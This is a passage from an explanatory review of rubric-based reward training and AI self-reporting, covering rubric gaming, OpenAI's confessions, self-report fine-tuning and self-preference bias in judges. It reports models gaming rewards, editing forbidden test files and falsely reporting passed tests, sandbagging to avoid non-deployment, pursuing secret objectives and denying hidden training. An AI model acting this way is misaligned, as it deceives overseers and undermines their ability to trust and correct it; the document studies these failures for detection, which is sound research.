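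The method in the table's second-last row also has a model rewrite each group and add a failure clause, a condition that voids the group, such as advice that delays urgent care. Without these clauses, the result on the physicians' criteria fell from 36.8 to 34.5. The clauses are only a partial remedy, because the groups' scores still add up and a model can make up for failing one group by scoring well on another. The trained model's answers were also still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

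One overall score did about as well as the groups. The improvement seems to come from no longer giving each item a fixed reward, and a developer can make that change without an elaborate form. RAND's comparison of grading methods also found little benefit in splitting up a rubric. In science, however, only the rewritten groups helped much, which suggests that their wording mattered.

### Dropping criteria at random

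*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

The problem they wanted to fix appears in their ordinary training runs, where GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model at intervals. On difficult medical questions, Sonnet's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, which is why developers often train with a weaker judge.

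Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores in the medical runs were nearly the same, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without. On the science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without. Dropout therefore mainly slows the decline. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

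Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, and otherwise the same trick still earns reward. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be random.

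A developer who stopped training at the peak would get much of the same benefit, but finding the peak usually takes an expensive judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. If training is teaching the model to meet the rubric, its answers with and without the rubric should become more alike. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it uses the rubric as the standard.

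### Rewarding precision and requiring evidence

If rubrics mostly reward inclusion, a developer can add a penalty for padding and errors. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, divide each answer into units of about a sentence and calculate its precision, the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. They then combine precision with recall, the weighted share of rubric criteria met. When the two count equally, the reward is

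reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that meets 90% of the rubric but is mostly padding (a precision of 0.2) gets a reward of 0.33 instead of 0.90. Adding another paragraph of safe advice can now lower the reward.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with each reward and had GPT-5.4 compare the results with the untrained model's answers, without a rubric. The trained model won 10.6% of comparisons with the usual reward and 68.0% with the new one. On HealthBench, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. Rubric coverage stayed about the same. Of these remedies, this one has the clearest evidence that training improved the answers, but it still depends on a judge that recognises false statements. It also uses the rubric to decide what is necessary, so it may count a useful warning as padding if the rubric's writer forgot to include it.

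To avoid giving credit for missing content, Fan and Yoon have the judge score separately whether the answer satisfies each criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. On medical research questions, their full method raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. The method also revised the rubrics during training, changed their weights, and added a separate reward for answers from which a reader model could recover specific facts, so the gain can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone.

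Developers can also look for defects in a rubric and repair them before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. This can be combined with the other remedies, but a rubric can't cover everything a model will learn to do.

Where an answer key exists, keeping it hidden from the model provides the most reliable check. In Zhou's experiment, the hidden key revealed a gap that neither the judge's scores nor a panel of other judges would have shown. For open-ended work, the closest equivalents are criteria that training never uses, such as the physicians' criteria, and judges that compare answers without the rubric. Both detect gaming but do not prevent it, and a developer who trains on them loses an independent check.

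### Where checklist rewards have worked

Rewarded checklists have also made models better. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. To write each one, a language model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each item 25 times and averaged the results, and small programs checked items such as whether a required word appeared. The weighted average determined which of two answers the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to prefer.

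The comparison included training with the same judge and almost the same prompt but no checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (following detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (meeting every constraint) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| IFEval (mostly format rules) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
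| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist improved every result, while the same judge without it improved none, which is good evidence that the structure itself helped. The programs explain only part of the gain, since training without them still raised the FollowBench score to 73.8. But the title somewhat overstates the result. Skywork, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, did better than the checklist on both sets of general requests, though it lowered scores on FollowBench and IFEval.

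Viswanathan and colleagues also saw gaming in early experiments, when their trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They then added a requirement to every checklist that the response be direct and contain no unnecessary material, and gave this requirement the highest possible weight.

Their training method may also have limited the problem. They trained on a fixed set of answer pairs collected from the original model. In the experiments with severe gaming, the model kept writing new answers and receiving new scores, so it could find a trick and then get more reward by using it more often.

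*Autorubric* reports a later success with continuous training of Qwen3-4B, using instruction-following prompts for which experts had written an average of about seven yes/no criteria. On 81 test prompts, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 while the average length fell by 33%, so longer answers don't explain the gain. The test was small, and the score during training began to fall in the fourth of five passes through the data.

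The type of task seems to matter a lot. Someone who asks for three sentences without commas has already stated most of what a good answer needs, so a checklist can cover nearly all of it. Medical advice depends more on judgment and on what the answer leaves out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same weighted sum lowered results on criteria outside the training rubric by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. It is not yet clear why the writing results improved.

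A model that helps set or apply its own standard doesn't always game it. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own rubric could write a few trivial criteria, and adds a reward for meeting an independent rubric. But *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) found that a model reasoned better after training that rewarded its reasoning only for meeting criteria it had proposed itself. Random rewards did not produce this improvement. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a model graded its own answers against rubrics written for each task, and preliminary tests found no decline in its ability to score answers during training. This model had to judge its answers against specific criteria, whereas the models in Africa and Ting's experiment could choose their own reward.

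## The case for rewarding the report for accuracy alone

When Africa and Ting rewarded models according to the grades the models gave themselves, the grades rose far above the quality of the work. Supporters of the fourth position blame the reward rather than self-assessment. They think a developer should reward a report only for its accuracy and never let an admission of failure lower the reward for the work. A model that has taken a shortcut then has nothing to gain by hiding it. The template matters less, and can have many fields or few, as long as a flattering entry earns no more than an equally accurate unflattering one.

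### Why stating the true probability pays

In the simplest version, the model gives one number, the probability q that its answer is right. The Brier score penalises the squared distance between that number and the result:

penalty = (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

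The last term is the same whatever the model states, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is 70%, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 50% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

The penalty has to be squared. If it were the plain distance between q and y, the same model would average a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence. Statisticians call the squared penalty a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its actual confidence.

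When a model controls both the answer and the stated probability, it can avoid any Brier penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a probability of 0. One remedy is to add a reward for correct answers, as in RLCR, a training method that *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the developer subtracts the Brier penalty. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports it honestly, then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model still gains by giving better answers.

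The other remedy, which OpenAI used, is to keep the rewards separate so that the reward for the report changes only how the model writes reports. OpenAI also lacked the Brier score's other requirement, a known result for each answer, because no answer key shows whether a model followed the spirit of its instructions.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output that the model writes after its answer, when a system message asks for it. The report has three parts:

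1. a list of all the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have met, including implicit ones
2. an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
3. a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls

During training, a separate judge scores the confession on how complete its list of objectives is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheated on a test undetected, it keeps the reward for cheating and can earn another for admitting it.

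OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating or inventing facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Those include cases in which it behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it left unreported is higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%.

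Models volunteer much less in their ordinary answers. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding models were given tests that contradicted the written specification. Three models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 (27%). One changed its program until the faulty test passed, then reported that all five tests passed. Another edited the test file in 18 episodes, which its instructions forbade, and called the edit a repair. The tasks and models differ from OpenAI's, so the figures don't measure the benefit of confessions, but they show why a developer might want a separate report.

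### When honesty pays

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even if a model learns to fool the judge of its answers, it usually won't learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because telling the truth is easier than maintaining a lie.

Their example is a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with an honest solution and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Tricking the judge pays. Suppose the judge of the confession is just as easy to fool and accepts a false denial 50% of the time. Honesty still pays if the judge accepts an honest admission more than 50% of the time. In general, the condition is

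chance that the judge accepts an honest admission > chance that it accepts a lie

Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A model that cheated on purpose can easily supply the evidence, such as the line of code that tricks the test. And a judge can check one specific admission more easily than search a whole answer for everything that might be wrong.

This works only if the confession and the task are rewarded separately. Suppose the model has gained 1 point on the task by using the trick, gets another if the judge accepts its confession, and the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of lies. The model then averages 1.9 points if it admits the trick and 1.5 if it denies it. If admitting the trick cancelled the task point, the model would average only 0.9 by admitting it and still 1.5 by denying it.

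The argument is weaker for subtle faults. Suppose a judge would notice a hidden shortcut only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time and mark the report as inaccurate. The model then does better by leaving out the shortcut and listing a few trivial problems instead. Rewarding accuracy works only as well as the judge can recognise it, and the faults developers most need to hear about may be ones the judge can't find unaided.

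### Training against a judge that could not count

OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model being tested had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge graded both the answers and the confessions.

The trained model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its actual length. During training, the judge missed more and more of the failures, while the model's confessions reported a growing share of them, eventually nearly 100%. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it had labelled the sentences but that the first one did not appear to have 12 words.

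A model could score 100% on this measure by confessing every time, but this model didn't do that. Its confessions were also accurate when its answers met the word counts, and more accurate than the judge's verdicts on the answers. This is good evidence that a model can learn to deceive a judge in one output and be honest with the same judge in another.

It is also a favourable case for confessions, because the fault was visible in the text and the judge could confirm it by counting the words in one sentence. An admission that a medical answer left out the most important risk would be much harder for a weak judge to check.

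### What the training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. They gave a judge a definition of the bad behaviour each evaluation was meant to provoke. The judge recorded whether the confession listed an objective as broken because of that behaviour, mentioned the behaviour elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out or denied it.

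Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model mostly reported good behaviour or did not raise the matter. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to report that it had broken a specific objective. Before training, it more often wrote that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

The change may have come from the model learning to check its work more thoroughly or to commit to a verdict, rather than becoming more honest. The evaluations tempted the model to misbehave but put little pressure on it to lie about this afterwards, so it is hard to tell from them which explanation is right. More thorough reports are still useful to a developer, but they may not stay reliable when a model has a reason to deceive.

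Results got worse on one evaluation, in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. This gives the model a reason to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In most of the cases that counted as missed confessions, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. The form covers whether the answer met each objective, but not why the model fell short.

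According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions therefore work best for deliberate misconduct, which seriously limits their use in ordinary self-assessment, where most errors are unintentional. Rewarding accuracy encourages a model to report the information it has, but it may have little about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour from a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did.

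### Confessions and chain-of-thought monitoring

Developers can also look for misbehaviour by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Models often mention a shortcut there before they take it. OpenAI considers the two methods complementary because the chain of thought can show how the model reached its answer, while a confession focuses on whether the model broke its instructions.

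Barak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as free of any pressure except to help with the task, whereas training pushes the confession towards honesty. The chain of thought could become hard to read as models change, but confessions might still work, because they did in tests where the model wrote no chain of thought.

The main weakness of confessions is their rigid form. A model may answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The field for uncertainties leaves some room for unexpected problems, but a chain of thought can contain anything that came up during the work.

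In a preliminary comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the chain of thought, the confession or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some. The test did not suit confessions well, because many of its questions were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, and a model can follow a hint without breaking any instruction. Barak and colleagues think cheating would be a fairer subject for the comparison but have not yet tested it.

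The judge needs no answer key to grade a confession, so a developer can request confessions throughout normal training and not only in specially built safety tests. However, OpenAI has so far trained them on a small scale and calls the work a proof of concept.

### Predicting a judge's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues used a method called Self-Evaluation Elicitation to train models to end every answer with a fixed report of five whole-number scores from 0 to 9, one for each quality being judged. A judge, GPT-5.4, scores the same answer on the same qualities. Here is an invented example.

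| Quality | Model's score | Judge's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Correctness | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Complexity | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The reward has one part for the quality of the answer and another for the accuracy of the prediction:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − mean difference / 9)²

Quality is the judge's average for the first three scores, divided by 9. In the example, this is 6/9, or 0.67. The mean difference is 9/5, or 1.8, so the accuracy part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The reward is 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.66. If the model had predicted all five scores exactly, the reward would have been 0.77. An answer without five readable scores gets −1, regardless of its quality.

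The model can't raise this reward by inflating its own scores, which is an improvement on Africa and Ting's self-graded models. But unlike the Brier score, the formula doesn't let the model express doubt. If the model thinks the judge will give an 8 for helpfulness with a probability of 60% and a 4 otherwise, it does best by predicting 8.

Training alternates between two phases. The first uses the reward above to improve both the answer and the prediction. The second replaces the model's predicted scores with the judge's actual scores and trains the model to write them, without directly training the rest of the answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues repeated this cycle 15 times with only 160 different examples.

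They measure what they call calibration with the accuracy part of the reward, so 1 would mean perfect agreement with the judge. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen3-4B scored 0.702 when it had only seen a few examples of the format, and 0.746 after this training. Its average error fell from about 1.5 points to about 1.2. The gain was larger on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, where the score rose from 0.504 to 0.609. An adapted version of RLCR reached 0.716 on AlpacaEval with about 5,000 examples.

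The high starting point suggests the model could already predict much of what a judge would think, and that training mostly brought out this ability. The learned scores also agreed better with two judges that Zhang, Shan and colleagues had not used in training. On AlpacaEval, agreement rose from 0.609 to 0.704 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.650 to 0.690 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

However, these figures show only that the model can predict other models' scores, which may be wrong. In Fan and Yoon's experiments, judges often gave credit for content that an answer didn't contain. A model that had learned to predict such a judge's scores would give itself the same undeserved credit and look well calibrated. Two other judges may make the same mistake. The experiment had no human ratings and only one training run per condition, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at recognising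 good answers or only at predicting the judges' scores.

The method is most useful when a developer already trusts the judge and wants to save the cost of running it. For example, a model that predicts a low score could pass the question to a stronger model.

### Learning to admit simple mistakes

Developers want honest reports about behaviour they can't easily reproduce in training, so it matters whether honesty about small things extends to serious ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested this in *Spilling the Beans* with a method they call self-report fine-tuning.

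Li and colleagues wrote 385 school-level factual questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the model gives the right answer and one in which it gives a wrong answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to imitate these 770 conversations, without using any reward.

They then gave the model an objective and strict instructions to keep it secret. In one task, it worked as a tutor but had to get a suspicious link to the user. In another, it had to book travel for a group while secretly using only one expensive airline. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

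The original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden goal every time, which gives an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. As with confessions, the training changed the model's reports but not its conduct, and it pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before.

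The interrogation worked best when it began with a choice between two statements, such as having or not having a secret objective, and then moved on to open questions. When Li and colleagues started with the open questions instead, the model denied or refused more often. Answering a narrow question first seems to have led the model to begin an honest account and then continue it. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

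In one variation, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions. They supplied the wrong answers as context, but did not train the model to write them. This model revealed no details of its secret objectives. Honesty seems to have spread only when the model learned to admit errors it would make itself.

The second variation used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model to call these answers wrong, but much of it returned when they trained the model to defend them, in line with what it believed. This is a problem for the view that developers should reward accuracy alone. A reward based on an answer key can conflict with what the model believes, and may then teach it to give the expected verdict instead of an honest one.

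The training may also have succeeded partly because it made the model less obedient in general. In these tests, an honest admission meant disobeying an instruction to keep a secret. When a user's instruction conflicted with the developer's, the model followed the developer in 61% of cases after training, down from 72% before. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. They also gave the model its objectives in the prompt, where it could read them. A model may find it harder to describe an objective it acquired in training.

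### A separate persona for the review

The side effects arose because Li and colleagues changed the same model that does the task. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Split Personality Training* by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. They keep the adapter off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answer, then switch it on and ask for a written review that ends in PASS or FAIL.

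To create training examples, Dietz and colleagues had a model do tasks under two prompts, one neutral and one designed to cause a problem such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews after seeing both prompts and both answers, so it could describe motives that a reader of the answer alone would not know about. The adapter then had to learn to report those motives.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of its reward model and to deny doing so. One such preference was for answers that give countries' populations in brackets. The results give each reviewer's performance on answers with and without such tricks.

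| Reviewer | Tricks detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama couldn't know the invented preferences, so it had to rely on whatever looked odd in the text. With the adapter, the model often named the exact preference it had exploited, and it did almost as well when the training examples contained nothing about exploiting rewards. A self-assessment can therefore reveal things an outside reviewer can't see, which is the strongest reason to ask a model about its own work.

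The gap in this comparison is somewhat too large, because Dietz and colleagues trained the adapter to write reviews but did not train the ordinary Llama to do so. It is also unclear how much the adapter uses the internal states that produced the answer. In the best version, the model with the adapter reprocesses the whole conversation. When the adapter had to work from the original internal states instead, overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

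Despite good results elsewhere, the adapter detected invented statistics very poorly unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model often doesn't know when it is making up a figure but does know when it is flattering someone. OpenAI's finding that confused models confess less often is consistent with this explanation.

The written reviews were more reliable than the PASS or FAIL at the end. The model sometimes described its trick correctly, then argued that the trick was legitimate in this case and gave itself a PASS. A developer whose program reads only the last field would miss the admission. The adapter can also be manipulated. An automated attacker that targeted the review directly typically needed about four attempts to get a PASS for a harmful answer.

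### False confessions and false denials

If admissions carry no penalty, a model might confess to things it hasn't done. A reward for accuracy should discourage this, because a false confession is as inaccurate as a false denial. But the judge has to check admissions as carefully as denials, because if it accepted every confession as accurate, the reward would train the model to confess to everything.

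Some models confess falsely without any such training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B model 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training, and four of its answers were false confessions. It answered yes to having a "hidden objective" but no to having a "secret objective". The answers seem to depend more on the wording of the questions than on any information the model has about itself.

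A version of the model did have a hidden objective, which was to exploit the preferences of reward models. It falsely denied having been trained to do this, and falsely confessed to a secret plan to take over the world.

The problem varies a lot between models. Cooney and colleagues also asked about four hidden behaviours from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models trained to have such behaviours. The ordinary Llama had none of them, but 17.5% to 20% of its answers about each one were false confessions. For two newer Qwen models, the figure was 0% to 2.5%. Templates with direct questions about misconduct may therefore work for one model and produce mostly noise for another.

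A detailed confession can still be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted hidden behaviour confessed to specific goals, such as increasing users' engagement and collecting more data. The details depended largely on the question.

When misbehaviour is rare, even a low rate of false confessions can make most confessions false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a trick, and a reviewer is as accurate as Dietz and colleagues' adapter. It will catch about 10 tricks but also flag about 47 of the 990 clean answers, so only about one flag in six will be right. That may be acceptable if a person or a program can check each flag quickly, but a confession can't be treated as proof.

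Denials are no more reliable. *AuditBench* shows that models confess to hidden behaviours less often after researchers train them not to. Any part of training that happens to reward denial could have a similar effect, which is why OpenAI keeps the confession's reward separate from all other rewards.

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether lie detectors could expose false denials. They trained models to hide something and confirmed from the chains of thought that the models knew what they were hiding. Three detectors that used the models' internal activity or the probabilities of their answers had a median accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which it revealed the secret.

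## Does the model know what the template asks it to report?

Rewarding a model for accurate reports works only if the model has accurate information to give. A template can elicit information that a free review would omit, but it can't supply information the model lacks. When an interviewer asks a candidate to describe a time they dealt with an angry customer, the candidate has a memory to search. The four positions on templates rest on different assumptions about how often a model has something similar to search.

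That depends on what the template requires. Suppose a model has written a program that calculates income tax. To report how often it would hide a failed test from its user, the model has to forecast its behaviour across many conversations that it can't see. To report whether the program handles a negative income correctly, it has to grade the program, which it can do from the code in front of it. The template might also require a statement of confidence, such as how likely the program is to be correct, from 0 to 100. This is useful if the number tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

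### Forecasting its own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* tested forecasts on nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, lying and breaking an airline's rules. The twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the last three each entered twice, with and without reasoning.

In one evaluation, models answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of many academic subjects, and a user then insisted that a different option was right. The researchers recorded how often each model dropped a correct answer in each subject and asked it to forecast that rate. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates. A model could therefore score well by forecasting higher rates for the subjects where it gave in more often, even if all its forecasts were too low. Any model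 that forecast the same rate for every subject scored 0, including Llama-3.3-70B, which always forecast 0%.

These are the average correlations across models and evaluations.

| Information in the question | Asked about the model itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the items helped the models forecast their own behaviour, but asking about them specifically did not, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Each model's forecasts correlated almost as strongly with the other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27), so they were mostly descriptions of how AI assistants behave in general.

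This is surprising because the models do behave differently from one another. The differences were small on factual accuracy, where most models do badly on the same subjects and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model. For breaking the airline's rules, the figure was about 97%, so the models had much more distinctive behavior to report. That behavior was also harder to forecast, because they saw only the opening of a long conversation.

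The form of the question made a large difference. When models chose which of two described situations was more likely to lead them to act in a certain way, the correlation was 0.22, almost as high as with the exact items. On the evaluation of tool misuse, every model that answered the direct question forecast a rate of 0% throughout, while the forced choice reached a correlation of 0.21. A forced choice doesn't require a model to state a rate of misconduct, and comparing two situations may be easier than estimating a percentage. The answers may still draw on general knowledge about AI assistants, and they give a developer a ranking of situations but no rates.

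A more precise definition did not help. The researchers gave six models a full account of how each test worked and what counted as the behaviour, without showing them any items. The correlation fell by an average of 0.06, which is within the range of chance. In one test, a clear definition of misconduct made the field less informative. The test was an exam that offered more points for answers the model believed were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would choose such answers 75% of the time on average, but 0% when the description defined the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points.

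Models also forecast better behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower if they saw the items. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves a higher rate. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the other comparisons. But they had predicted in advance that forecasts would be too low on eight evaluations, and this was true for all eight.

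Some of the understatement may come from how models interpret the question. When asked what they "would" do, they often state a policy, such as "I would not", instead of estimating a frequency. In a test of wording on the six smaller models, 72% of forecasts about the model itself were exactly 0. The share fell to 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the final question to AI agents in general.

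Reluctance to admit misconduct can't fully explain the inaccurate forecasts. On four evaluations, researchers tried a technique from opinion surveys in which the model states only how many behaviours on a list it would show. The model doesn't have to admit to any particular behaviour, and the researchers work out the sensitive one by subtraction. Forecasts obtained this way still had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour on those evaluations.

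The frontier models' direct forecasts were not detectably better than those of the smaller models. The estimated gain in correlation was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

Past measurements are more useful than a model's self-assessment. Given their own measured rates in other situations, models made forecasts that reached 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. Using the average behaviour of the other models as the forecast, which requires no questions, reached 0.53. Trained self-reports such as OpenAI's confessions avoid much of this problem because they cover what the model has just done, not what it would do elsewhere.

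### Grading a finished answer

A model that grades its own answer has the evidence in front of it. The main obstacle is self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than they deserve, relative to other models' outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this in twelve models that both wrote answers and judged everyone's answers against rubrics. They used the ratio

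self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A failure is a criterion that an answer does not meet, and unrelated models are those from other model families. Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 criteria and the judge wrongly passes 15 of them, or 30%. If it wrongly passes an average of 20% of the failures in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 30% / 20% = 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes the same share of failures in its own answers and in unrelated models' answers has a ratio of 1.

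Two of the benchmarks had criteria that a program could check, so a wrong verdict could not be blamed on vague wording. On instructions such as "use no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the ratios were close to 1 and only two were clearly beyond chance. On coding problems, where the judge decided whether a program passed each of a set of tests, eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 even though 97% of its verdicts were correct.

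| Judge on the coding tests | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38%) | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 396 of 1,042 (38%) | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60 of 953 (6%) | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 could have both a high ratio and high accuracy because its programs passed 94% of the tests, so its own failures were a tiny part of what it judged. The 128 wrong passes made up about 0.2% of its verdicts. Its ratio was high mainly because it rarely passed other models' failures. Claude Haiku was equally lenient with its own work, but its ratio was much lower because it was lenient with other models too.

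For self-assessment, the 38% matters more than the ratio. A developer who relied on GPT-5 to check its own code would miss more than a third of the failed tests, despite its 97% accuracy. A model with a low ratio can also be a poor judge. Qwen3 235B showed no favouritism and accepted few failing programs, but a third of its verdicts were wrong, nearly all because it rejected programs that had passed.

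GPT-5's ratio is high partly because a strong programmer's remaining bugs are subtle, and any judge might miss them. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on itself and on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only the 209 tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 12.8, which is much lower than 20 but still indicates bias.

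A model that accepts its own wrong answers may be repeating a mistake rather than favouring its own work. If it misreads a problem when writing a program, it is likely to misread it again when judging the program. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models it tested on medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. The difference remained after statistically adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors. This adjustment can't separate a preference for the model's own work from blind spots that affect both the answer and the check.

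A template can do little about such a blind spot, but the models don't approve every answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model leaned strongly towards "yes" when asked whether its own answers were correct. When it checked wrong answers it had not written, it then gave a different answer for 75% of those that were hardest to reject and 99% of those unrelated to the question. Its verdicts depended on how plausible the answer was to it, and a model's own mistakes are usually plausible to that model.

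Pombal and colleagues compared self-preference under rubrics, pairwise comparison (the judge picks the better of two answers) and direct scoring (the judge gives one overall score). They did this only with the open-weight models, on the checkable instructions. Pairwise comparison produced by far the strongest self-preference, perhaps because the judge can more easily recognise its own answer beside another model's. Rubrics and direct scoring were about equally biased, so splitting a score into yes/no criteria did not make judges fairer to other models.

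Judges showed slightly more self-preference when given the criteria one at a time than all at once. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for the judge to explain away a failure. Developers often separate criteria to reduce the halo effect, but in a self-assessment this may increase self-preference. Having GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason longer before judging did not reduce their self-preference either.

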